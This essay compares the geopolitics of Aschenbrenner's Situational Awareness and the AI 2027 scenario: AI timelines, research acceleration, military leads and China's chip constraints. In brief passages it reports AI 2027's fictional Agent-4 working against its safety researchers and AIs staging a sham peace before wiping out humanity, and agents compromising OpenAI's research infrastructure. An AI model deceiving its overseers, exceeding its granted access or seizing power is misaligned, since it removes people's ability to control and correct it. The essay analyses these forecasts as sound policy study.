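# The geopolitics of Situational Awareness and AI 2027 compared

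## The two works and the sequence of events in each

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* (2024) and *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, forecast how artificial intelligence might develop in the second half of the 2020s and how the United States and China would respond. *Situational Awareness* is a series of essays, while *AI 2027* is a story told month by month, with two endings. Both extrapolate from trends in computing power and AI ability to a contest between the two countries over machines far more capable than any person.

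Situational Awareness and AI 2027 describe broadly the same chain of events. AI systems become good enough to do AI research themselves, which speeds up progress. Officials in Washington come to see AI as a matter of national security and get involved in the companies that build it. China mobilises as well, and its spies target American models. The two works differ on when these things happen, in what order, and how the contest ends.

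### Authors, form and readers

Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated at nineteen, first in his class, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. He then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. By his own account, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and the company treated that as a leak. The essays came out in June 2024, alongside an investment fund he had founded to focus on advanced AI, so he had a financial interest in the subject.

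The essays in *Situational Awareness* run to 165 pages and about 50,000 words. Aschenbrenner writes in the first person and argues that AI will reach human level around 2027 and then surpass it, that American companies are leaving their secrets open to Chinese spies, and that the US government will end up running AI development. Axios condensed the argument into ten points for general readers in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Its reporters warned of "lots of speculation and projection" but thought the essays usefully summarized what senior people in Silicon Valley were telling one another.

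Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI too, and left in mid-2024 after a public break. He founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, partly to write a sequel to a 2021 blog post that tried to describe the world of 2026. His co-authors on the scenario were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong record in forecasting competitions; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student; and Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger. In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander, whose job was to make the forecast readable, disclaimed credit for its content.

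AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025 as a website with charts, footnotes and research supplements. Its main characters are invented. OpenBrain is the leading American AI company, and its successive models are called Agent-1 to Agent-5. DeepCent is the leading Chinese company. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio recommended AI 2027, which also offered prizes for rival scenarios. Aschenbrenner and the AI 2027 team both explained their work at length on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, so the two audiences probably overlap a good deal.

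### Terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work that skilled people do. *AI 2027* defines superintelligence as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task. *Situational Awareness* uses the term more loosely, for systems "much smarter than humans".

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI, measured in operations or in chips of a standard type. AI 2027 estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. In the scenario, OpenBrain's new datacentres can support a training run of 10^28 operations, about 500 times as many.

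Aschenbrenner measures AI progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. He estimates that training compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, a little over threefold, and that better algorithms add about the same. Together they give a tenfold gain each year and a ten-thousandfold gain over four years. He also counts "unhobbling", his word for changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out tasks. He compares GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-schooler. Another jump of that size would bring AGI by 2027, which he calls "strikingly plausible". His forecast depends on this analogy as well as on the growth estimates, which anyone can check.

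Both works then rely on an intelligence explosion, the rapid progress that follows when AI systems do AI research. Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AGI copies making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. AI 2027 tracks the same process with a progress multiplier, which measures how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than without it. OpenBrain's multiplier is 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. The multiplier excludes growth in compute, which supplies about half of AI progress and continues at its ordinary rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

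A country's lead is how far its best AI is ahead of the other country's, usually given in months. A rival can shorten that lead by stealing model weights or algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI, and anyone who copies the file containing them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are unpublished research ideas that make training more effective, and many are simple enough to pass on in conversation.

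### The political steps, by date

Aschenbrenner gives most of his dates for political events in one essay, *IV. The Project* (2024). The Project is his name for a government-led American effort to build AGI. His dates are ranges of a year or more, while *AI 2027* specifies the month. The events in the right-hand column below are fictional.

| Date | *Situational Awareness* | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
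| Mid-2026 | No dated step | China begins to nationalise AI research and to gather its compute at one site |
| Late 2026 | Earliest start for The Project | The US Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| 2026/27 | The mood in Washington turns sombre; officials ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | February 2027: China steals the weights of Agent-2, and the president authorises cyberattacks in reply |
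| 2027/28 | The Project is under way | August 2027: the White House draws up plans for seizing datacentres, for military strikes and for an arms control treaty |
| | | October 2027: after a leak to the press, company leaders and officials form an Oversight Committee to govern OpenBrain; the story then splits |
| 2028/29 | The intelligence explosion is under way | Race ending: superintelligence has existed since December 2027. Slowdown ending: US–China talks fail in December 2027 and superintelligence arrives in April 2028 |
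| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists | Race ending: the two countries' AIs arrange a sham peace in 2029 and wipe out humanity in 2030 |

AI 2027 has two endings, which differ in how OpenBrain responds when its safety researchers suspect its model Agent-4 of working against them. In the race ending, the Oversight Committee keeps using Agent-4, while in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up its lead to build a safer replacement.

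The two works put the government takeover and the intelligence explosion in opposite order. In *Situational Awareness*, the government takes charge in 2027 or 2028, and the intelligence explosion follows about a year later. In *AI 2027*, the explosion comes first. Officials tighten OpenBrain's security from February 2027, but by the time they sit on a committee that governs the company, Agent-4 is already producing a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

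In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner is sure the government will step in but unsure when. He fears that if it waits until the very end, the secrets and weights will already have been stolen. Something similar happens to OpenBrain in *AI 2027*.

### What kind of claim each work makes

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim about The Project is "not normative, but descriptive." He predicts government control, whether or not anyone likes it, because he thinks no government will leave AI to a start-up if it becomes as powerful as he expects. But the essay is also full of advice. He calls The Project the only sane option, and wants it to begin early and include democratic allies. Someone could accept the prediction and reject the advice, or the reverse. He leaves open whether the government would do the job well.

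The prediction is also broad. Situational Awareness would count a joint venture, or a relationship like the one the Pentagon has with Boeing, as well as literal nationalisation. That makes the prediction more likely to come true but harder to test, because the Defense Department already buys AI from private companies and it isn't clear where procurement ends and The Project begins. Situational Awareness does give some more specific signs. The leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure site.

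AI 2027 states its aim as "predictive accuracy" and says it recommends neither ending. It considers slowing down the better choice where the story splits, but rejects much else that happens in both branches.

AI 2027 presents its race ending, which was written first, as the outcome that seemed most plausible. Its slowdown ending describes what would most likely keep humans in control from the same starting point. Because the slowdown ending answers this narrower question, it is a misreading to treat the two endings as equally likely forecasts.

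The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI (their mode), but their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds of arriving, were later. A forecaster's median can fall later than the mode when they think AGI might arrive soon but might also take much longer. Alexander reported at the launch that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and that other members of the team had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

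Another reason not to take the calendar in AI 2027 literally is that a long sequence of likely events is unlikely to happen in full. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence happens about one time in nine. AI 2027 describes its story as one of many possible futures. It treats the part up to the end of 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because after that point AI starts to speed up its own development and straight-line extrapolation stops working. It says the climb during 2027 from a capable research engineer to a system better than all humans at everything could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than in the story.

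### Where the dates stand in December 2026

In July 2025 the authors added a year and a half to their median timeline for a superhuman coder, an AI that does the job of the best human programmer faster and more cheaply. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

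The large change in forecasts came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive during 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. They define this as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all its human ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. *AI 2027* puts a similar milestone in August 2027. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50 per cent chance of the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029.

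A report from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, influenced Lifland and colleagues most. METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading American AI company, was making progress at about twice the historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which puts actual progress five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching such a figure by November.

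The forecast relies heavily on one estimate of one company, but the forecasters also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They could not establish why their own model had missed the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and worries that some people are now overreacting.

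In an earlier check, however, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events and found progress running at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to about 75 per cent in July. The two results are compatible because the grading averages many measures of AI progress, while the November figure covers only how much AI is speeding up research, which can be ahead of the scenario while other measures are behind.

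The political steps are harder to assess because most are not due yet. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essays on a personal website, found in May 2026 that most of the technical and industrial forecasts it examined had come true or were on course. On the political side, however, the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, no coalition of democracies had formed, and Washington had loosened its export controls.

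There are signs of the change of mood that Aschenbrenner expected around 2026/27. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that the Trump administration has begun to rethink its hands-off approach to AI. The causes it gives include models that got round their guardrails and a quarrel with Anthropic over how the Defense Department may use its AI. Neither is a belief that superintelligence is near, which Aschenbrenner thought would frighten officials into action.

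China's centralisation is the only large political step in AI 2027 whose date has already passed. The scenario places the theft, the Oversight Committee and both endings in 2027 or later. Situational Awareness gives ranges of dates, and its range for The Project runs to the end of 2028.

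## How faster AI progress becomes a national security matter

In both works, governments become alarmed because AI is progressing so quickly. Aschenbrenner extends a trend until AI can do AI research, then argues that the country with the best AI would pull decades ahead of its rivals in military technology. *AI 2027* describes a similar progression but gives month-by-month figures for the pace of research, and its fictional officials worry about hacking well before they worry about superintelligence.

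### Counting orders of magnitude

In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner starts with how much companies had already scaled up training compute, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 operations to train in 2019, and GPT-4 took between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 in 2023. He puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or roughly 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs). He estimates that better algorithms added another 1 to 2 OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6.

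The algorithmic part is harder to measure because the leading laboratories have stopped publishing their efficiency gains, so Aschenbrenner relies on proxies. In image recognition, where most research was public, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The cost of getting half the questions right on a test of competition mathematics fell about a thousandfold in under two years, but this is the cost of running a model, which may fall faster or slower than the cost of training one.

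If both trends continue from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, they add up to four OOMs. Aschenbrenner's best guess is about five, with a range of three to six. The extra OOM appears to come from compute. He thinks two OOMs of extra compute are very likely by then, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, but closer to three is only plausible, in a cluster costing over $100 billion. His headline figure, a 100,000-fold increase, therefore depends on the more ambitious compute estimate.

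Unhobbling adds further gains, which he admits are the hardest to quantify. His best evidence comes from METR's agent tasks. The base GPT-4 model completed 5 per cent of them, and the version OpenAI released completed 20 per cent. Better training and tools later raised the figure to nearly 40 per cent with the same underlying model. He guesses that such gains are about as large as those from compute or algorithms.

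A shortage of text could stop the trend. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while a large public copy of the web, with duplicates removed, holds about 30 trillion. Aschenbrenner sees "a very real chance things stall out" but bets that companies will find ways to learn more from less data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that data could still hold back self-improving AI. However, METR recently estimated that Anthropic is progressing at about twice the historical rate, which is hard to reconcile with a general stall.

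### From automated research to a military lead

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner estimates that the computers of 2027 could run AI equivalent to 100 million human researchers, soon working at up to 100 times human speed. He expects them to make algorithmic progress only about ten times faster, which would still fit a decade's progress into a year. The speedup is limited because researchers learn by running experiments, and the supply of compute for experiments doesn't grow with the number of researchers.

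Situational Awareness also describes a slower scenario, in which some parts of AI research take longer to automate. AI speeds up the research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026/27, at least 3 times in 2027/28 and at least 10 times in 2028/29. Superintelligent systems then work on robotics, weapons and the rest of science, and do a century's worth of research in less than a decade.

*Situational Awareness* uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a lead would matter. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the result to a lead of 20 to 30 years in technologies such as guided munitions, early stealth,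 and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

If superintelligence packs a century of military technology into a decade, each year of lead equals about ten years of weapons development at the usual pace. A lead of two or three years would then match the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War. A one-year lead would fall well short of that gap, although Aschenbrenner thinks "a year or two or three" could be enough.

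Situational Awareness makes a different, more tentative argument for why a lead of only months would matter. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from systems far above it. The first superintelligences might then be decisive before anyone had deployed them widely. They might hack an enemy's forces to shut them down, threaten its leaders with swarms of small drones, or design biological weapons.

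Aschenbrenner thinks the advantage from superintelligence would probably hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the arsenal, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that survived. Without the ability to retaliate, a country couldn't deter an attack. He therefore puts superintelligence in a different class from hypersonic missiles or stealth, where a country that falls behind can compensate with other strengths.

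Aschenbrenner expects the same signs to alert both Washington and Beijing: leaps in ability, the first automation of software engineers, soaring AI revenue and trillion-dollar clusters. At least one of these, AI revenue, was behind his schedule in 2026. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reports that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $25 billion a year that spring and Anthropic's at just under $20 billion, well below the $100 billion a year he had sketched.

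### The progress multiplier

*AI 2027* uses a progress multiplier instead of a trend line. OpenBrain's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026. It covers the whole research process, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to finish.

The multiplier describes relative speed, and a high one might not last. Suppose human researchers would halve the cost of training a given model every year. At a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but diminishing returns and physical limits might end the burst within weeks, after only five to ten halvings.

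In both AI 2027 and Situational Awareness, limited compute for experiments holds back research. In AI 2027, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet its research goes only 4 times as fast as it would without AI. By September it has 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better than any human at AI research and thinking roughly 50 times as fast, and the research speed-up reaches 50 times. Aschenbrenner assumes far more AI workers but estimates only a tenfold speed-up, which he calls conservative. The main difference is timing, since OpenBrain reaches a tenfold speed-up in June 2027, while the slower version in Situational Awareness reaches it in 2028 or 2029.

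In AI 2027, OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to government officials in February 2027, and they are most interested in its hacking ability. Agent-2 is a little worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can look for weaknesses at once and exploit them faster than defenders can respond. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. By then AI has also tripled the speed of research, but the officials don't respond to this multiplier at first. A twofold or threefold speed-up is easy to dismiss as the equivalent of good personal assistants.

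By August the multiplier is 25 and defence officials have grown worried. They ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattack. Aschenbrenner makes similar claims, but AI 2027 presents them as questions and doesn't answer them at this point in the story. The difference may matter little politically, because an official who merely suspects that a short lead could be decisive already has a reason to fear losing it.

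### What a two-month lag is worth

In AI 2027, the fictional company DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain in August 2027. Algorithmic improvements normally account for about half of AI progress. They now happen 25 times as fast as usual, while compute grows at its usual rate, so overall progress is (25 + 1) / 2 = 13 times as fast as normal. At that rate, OpenBrain makes 26 months of ordinary progress in two months.

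The same sum for other dates in the story gives these figures.

| Date in *AI 2027* | Progress multiplier | Overall pace | Two months' lag, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | 5 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 11 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | 26 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | 51 |

The twenty-six-month gap falls within the one to three years that Aschenbrenner calls decisive, and it is growing. China's multiplier in August is 10, so its overall pace is 5.5 times normal, and if nothing changes it falls another seven and a half months of ordinary progress behind every month.

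This calculation overstates the leader's advantage because it applies August's pace to the whole two months, although the multiplier was only 10 in June. Averaging the June and August figures gives an overall multiplier of about 9 and a lag of 18 or 19 months. The even split between algorithms and compute is also a rough estimate, and adding the two halves ignores how they depend on each other.

A more serious problem is that the two works measure leads in different units. AI 2027 uses months of ordinary progress, while Aschenbrenner uses calendar years, during which he expects AI to improve much faster than it does now. His two-year lead is therefore a far wider gap than AI 2027's 26 months. At his trend rate of about one OOM a year, 26 months comes to a little over two OOMs, less than half the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That would be a large difference between two AI systems, but it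 would give the leader a large military advantage only if it could turn research into weapons before the other side caught up.

### Obstacles to faster research

Aschenbrenner considers compute for experiments the most important bottleneck, but argues that automated researchers could use it more efficiently. They could test ideas on small models, avoid bugs, and learn to predict which experiments are worth running. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that getting things right the first time would cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of 3 to 10. The best counterargument he had heard came from his friend James Bradbury. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine-learning researchers yet contribute little to progress at the frontier, which Bradbury attributes to their lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that most academics work on the wrong problems and don't know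 what the companies know. That may well be true, and would make academics a poor test, but it isn't evidence that extra researchers can make up for scarce compute.

Another objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner accepts this but offers a rough calculation. Algorithms became about 100 times more efficient over four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. If a hundredfold gain takes only ten times the effort, and automated researchers can turn that gain into a hundred times more research, progress can keep accelerating. He adds that even if it can't, a one-off millionfold increase in effort would still produce a surge. But compute also grew quickly over those four years, and some of the progress he credits to researchers may have come from the extra compute. If so, adding researchers alone would achieve less.

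Factories are less of an obstacle at this stage because AI could improve rapidly through better software on existing chips, as the research organisation Forethought points out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every human workday in its research organisation. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind such figures, because compute and the tasks hardest to automate will increasingly limit it.

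A follow-up on 18 November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running finished models. OpenAI's researchers still clearly find the agents useful, as the median researcher was using $2,400 worth a day at list prices, about four times the August figure.

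Unevenness matters because the slowest part of a job limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI did 70 per cent of a researcher's work instantly and none of the rest, the job would go at most 3.3 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go at most ten times as fast. A multiplier of 25 requires AI to take over at least 96 per cent of the work, including the planning that OpenAI's staff still do themselves.

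Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the new data to challenge the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario suggested that if the trend kept accelerating, AI could by March 2027 complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person years. Naam calculates that, at that reliability, task lengths on the scenario's curve are 111 times longer than those in OpenAI's internal data and 114 times longer than those in Google's. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October.

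The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the scenario's curve comes from benchmark tasks, which are tidier than real research. But the multiplier is supposed to measure real research. Agents that need supervision can still save a lot of time, so Naam's figures are compatible with the estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. They give little support to the idea that a multiplier of 10 or 25 is close.

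### From research to weapons

Even if the multiplier reaches 25, it applies to AI research, and nothing in the worked example speeds up the building of submarines, sensors or interceptors. The 1991 coalition had a lead in weapons that already existed in large numbers and had trained crews. A laboratory 26 months ahead in AI does not yet have such weapons or crews.

Aschenbrenner answers that AI will build the factories too. He thinks robotics is mainly a software problem that automated researchers would soon solve, and he expects military competition to force governments to clear away regulations that slow production. But he allows that robots might cause a delay of "a few years", because they must be tested in the physical world and the first ones built by hand. His argument for a decisive lead still holds after such a delay if the lead is several years, but not if it is only months, because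 the rival may also have superintelligence by the time the drones and interceptors exist. In AI 2027, DeepCent, at 5.5 times the normal pace, would need less than five months to reach the level OpenBrain had in August 2027.

Armed forces would also have to adopt what the laboratories invent. In *AI 2027*, bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the Defense Department's adoption of OpenBrain's AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing the red tape that makes advanced AI hard to use in government. Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down, but still thinks older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years."

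Disarming a nuclear power would be harder than defeating Iraq in the Gulf War. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could win despite some failures. Against a nuclear power, the attacker would have to find and disable nearly every warhead at about the same time, using systems that nobody had tried in war, and a handful of surviving warheads could destroy the attacker's cities. Aschenbrenner describes several ways superintelligence might do this, but he doesn't estimate how reliable any of them would be, which a leader would want to know before attacking. The rival might also act first. Aschenbrenner warns that countries would have a strong incentive to disable an enemy's AI clusters before its lead became overwhelming.

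### Hacking as the first alarm

Hacking needs no factories, so it is the most plausible way for an AI lead of months to matter. But even in AI 2027, a US cyberattack on DeepCent's computers in February 2027 does no serious immediate damage, because China has already cut external connections and walled off its internal systems. Countries could protect their nuclear forces in the same way, and fear of superhuman hackers would give them a reason to do it early.

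Events at OpenAI in summer 2026 show how hacking ability can change a company's priorities. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with significant new restrictions. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's own safety framework, and OpenAI confined work on Astra to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent, but other models took up most of the freed capacity and the total hardly changed. OpenAI had tightened security around Astra without doing less research overall. In AI 2027, the White House similarly adds security requirements to OpenBrain's contract in February 2027 and lets the work continue.

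There is less evidence that AI's hacking ability has influenced governments. The guardrail failures that the Arms Control Association cites as one cause of the Trump administration's rethink cover much more than hacking. They resemble the scenario's first stage of alarm because both involve worries about existing AI, but in the scenario AI doesn't rise from fifth to second priority until February 2027.

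## China's national AI effort and its shortage of chips

Both works predict that China's leaders will reach the same conclusion as Washington and commit the state to supporting AI, but they disagree about what would hold China back. Aschenbrenner thinks the largest AI systems will depend above all on electricity and construction, both of which are Chinese strengths. In *AI 2027*, China has the electricity but never gets enough chips.

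### Aschenbrenner's case that China can catch up

In June 2024 Aschenbrenner rated Chinese models as at best equal to second-tier American labs' models. He compared China to Google in late 2022, which seemed far behind OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT but had not yet made AI its priority. A year and a half later, Google was a serious rival. He allowed that the Chinese government might bungle its effort or overregulate AI, but he "wouldn't count on it".

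Aschenbrenner's argument starts with China's apparent ability to make 7 nanometre (nm) chips. Chipmakers name their manufacturing processes in nanometres, and a smaller number generally means more transistors in the same space. He thought 7 nm was good enough because Nvidia's A100 was also a 7 nm chip. Huawei's Ascend 910B cost about $17,000 and performed about as well as an A100. Nvidia's newer H100 was perhaps three times as powerful and cost $20,000 to $25,000, so a Chinese buyer paid two to three times as much for the same computing power.

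Aschenbrenner thought China could afford higher chip manufacturing costs. By his figures, manufacturing accounts for less than 20 per cent of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips account for 50 to 60 per cent of the cost of a datacentre. If manufacturing cost three times as much, the datacentre would cost at most about a quarter more. But this assumes that China can make enough chips, and he called how many it can make a critical open question.

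Situational Awareness treats power as a harder problem than chips. It expects a trillion-dollar training cluster to need 100 gigawatts. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total, while American capacity had barely grown. American projects can also spend ten years on permits and environmental review. China might therefore build bigger clusters than the United States.

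Aschenbrenner sees algorithms as America's main advantage. He thinks that within a few years, better methods could be worth as much as a cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he believes the laboratories' security is so poor that China will steal the methods. He argues that China would have the know-how to use them, because its companies can already manage large training runs and someone could explain the rest in an hour's call.

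### Why chips decide the contest in AI 2027

In AI 2027, China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI compute in mid-2026. Its own chips are about three years behind the best from Taiwan, and DeepCent's models are six months behind OpenBrain's. The General Secretary has long preferred factories to software companies, but he gives in to the hawks and begins to nationalise AI research. Companies share ideas at first, and by the end of the year they also share model weights and divide work between their datacentres. Over about twelve months, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

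In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government also creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a huge datacentre and secure housing for researchers, and sends more than 80 per cent of new chips there. Almost half of China's AI compute goes to the collective, while much of the rest runs services such as social media recommendations or sits in small, scattered clusters. A footnote adds that Tianwan has enough power for the largest single cluster in the world but is at least a year away from having the chips to use it. China has outbuilt the United States on power at this site, as Aschenbrenner predicted.

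The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, defends this in *Why America Wins*. It estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of advanced AI chips, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the best chips and depends on equipment from America and its allies. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The project doubts that China can make large numbers of competitive chips before the early 2030s.

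Electricity matters less in AI 2027 because China's shortage of chips limits how much power its datacentres can use. OpenBrain uses 6 gigawatts in 2026, a small fraction of the 100 gigawatts Aschenbrenner envisions for later clusters. AI 2027 concedes that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, since power becomes a serious limit only when clusters get much larger.

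The two works also disagree about algorithms. The AI Futures Project expects algorithmic secrets to spread mostly by ordinary means, as researchers change jobs, read rivals' papers and try out rivals' models. It doubts that either country could gain a large algorithmic lead, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks America could keep a tenfold advantage if it improved security. He therefore wants to lock down the laboratories. The AI Futures Project would prefer that the two countries stopped racing, but it considers enforcing chip controls the most important step for anyone who wants America to stay ahead.

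China also has four times America's population and produces twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The team argues that a two- to fourfold advantage in talent would barely matter, because in its model of the intelligence explosion, a thousand times more research talent makes progress only 25 times faster. But if each doubling of talent speeds up research by the same percentage, those figures imply that a fourfold advantage would make research about 1.9 times as fast. The real effect would probably be smaller, because the modelled AI researchers are as good as the best humans. Still, DeepCent works at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, so even part of that gain would matter. The team makes a stronger argument when it questions whether China has such an advantage, since American companies recruit from the whole world.

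### What China gains by pooling its chips

National totals exaggerate America's advantage because the country's chips are divided among competing companies. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, barely 1 per cent. If China used existing chips to put 10 per cent of the world's advanced compute into one project, that project would have about ten times as much as DeepSeek.

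The table gives shares of world AI compute in August 2027 of the story. The last row describes a White House contingency plan.

| | China | United States | American advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 10% | 70% | 7 to 1 |
| Leading project | 10% | 20% | 2 to 1 |
| Leading project if OpenBrain gets its American rivals' datacentres | 10% | 50% | 5 to 1 |

By pooling its chips, China cuts a sevenfold disadvantage to a twofold one. Pooling is China's only advantage at this point in the story, and the United States could copy it. AI 2027 also assumes that China centralises quickly and almost completely, which it considers generous to China. Putting the chips at a single site makes them easier to protect from hackers, but also makes them an obvious target for the strikes that the Pentagon plans in August 2027.

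### Huawei's output in 2026

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, so its output is a good test of the two accounts. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also far more powerful. Huawei's output would supply as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

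Aschenbrenner was roughly right about the price of Chinese chips but wrong about their quantity. Assuming that Huawei's new Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's B300 offers 3.4 times as much computing per dollar, a somewhat larger gap than he found in 2024. The two chips offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar, which matters more for some work.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that Huawei still used Western memory, and was surprised that export controls didn't cover it. Huawei now depends on old stock, smuggling and a young Chinese memory industry. About a third of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 use foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

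China was also less able to make its own processors than it appeared. Aschenbrenner treated the 910B as a Chinese-made chip, manufactured by SMIC. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that Huawei obtained about 3 million processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, from TSMC through a Chinese proxy company. These dies went into the 910B and its successor, the 910C.

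Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030, which supports the three-year lag in *AI 2027*. The scenario's forecast of Huawei's production has also been close, partly by luck. It has Huawei add 2 million 910Cs in the year to mid-2026, equivalent to 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March, but it rates each chip almost twice as highly, so the total is equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

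Huawei already cannot meet demand in China for its AI chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling them abroad.

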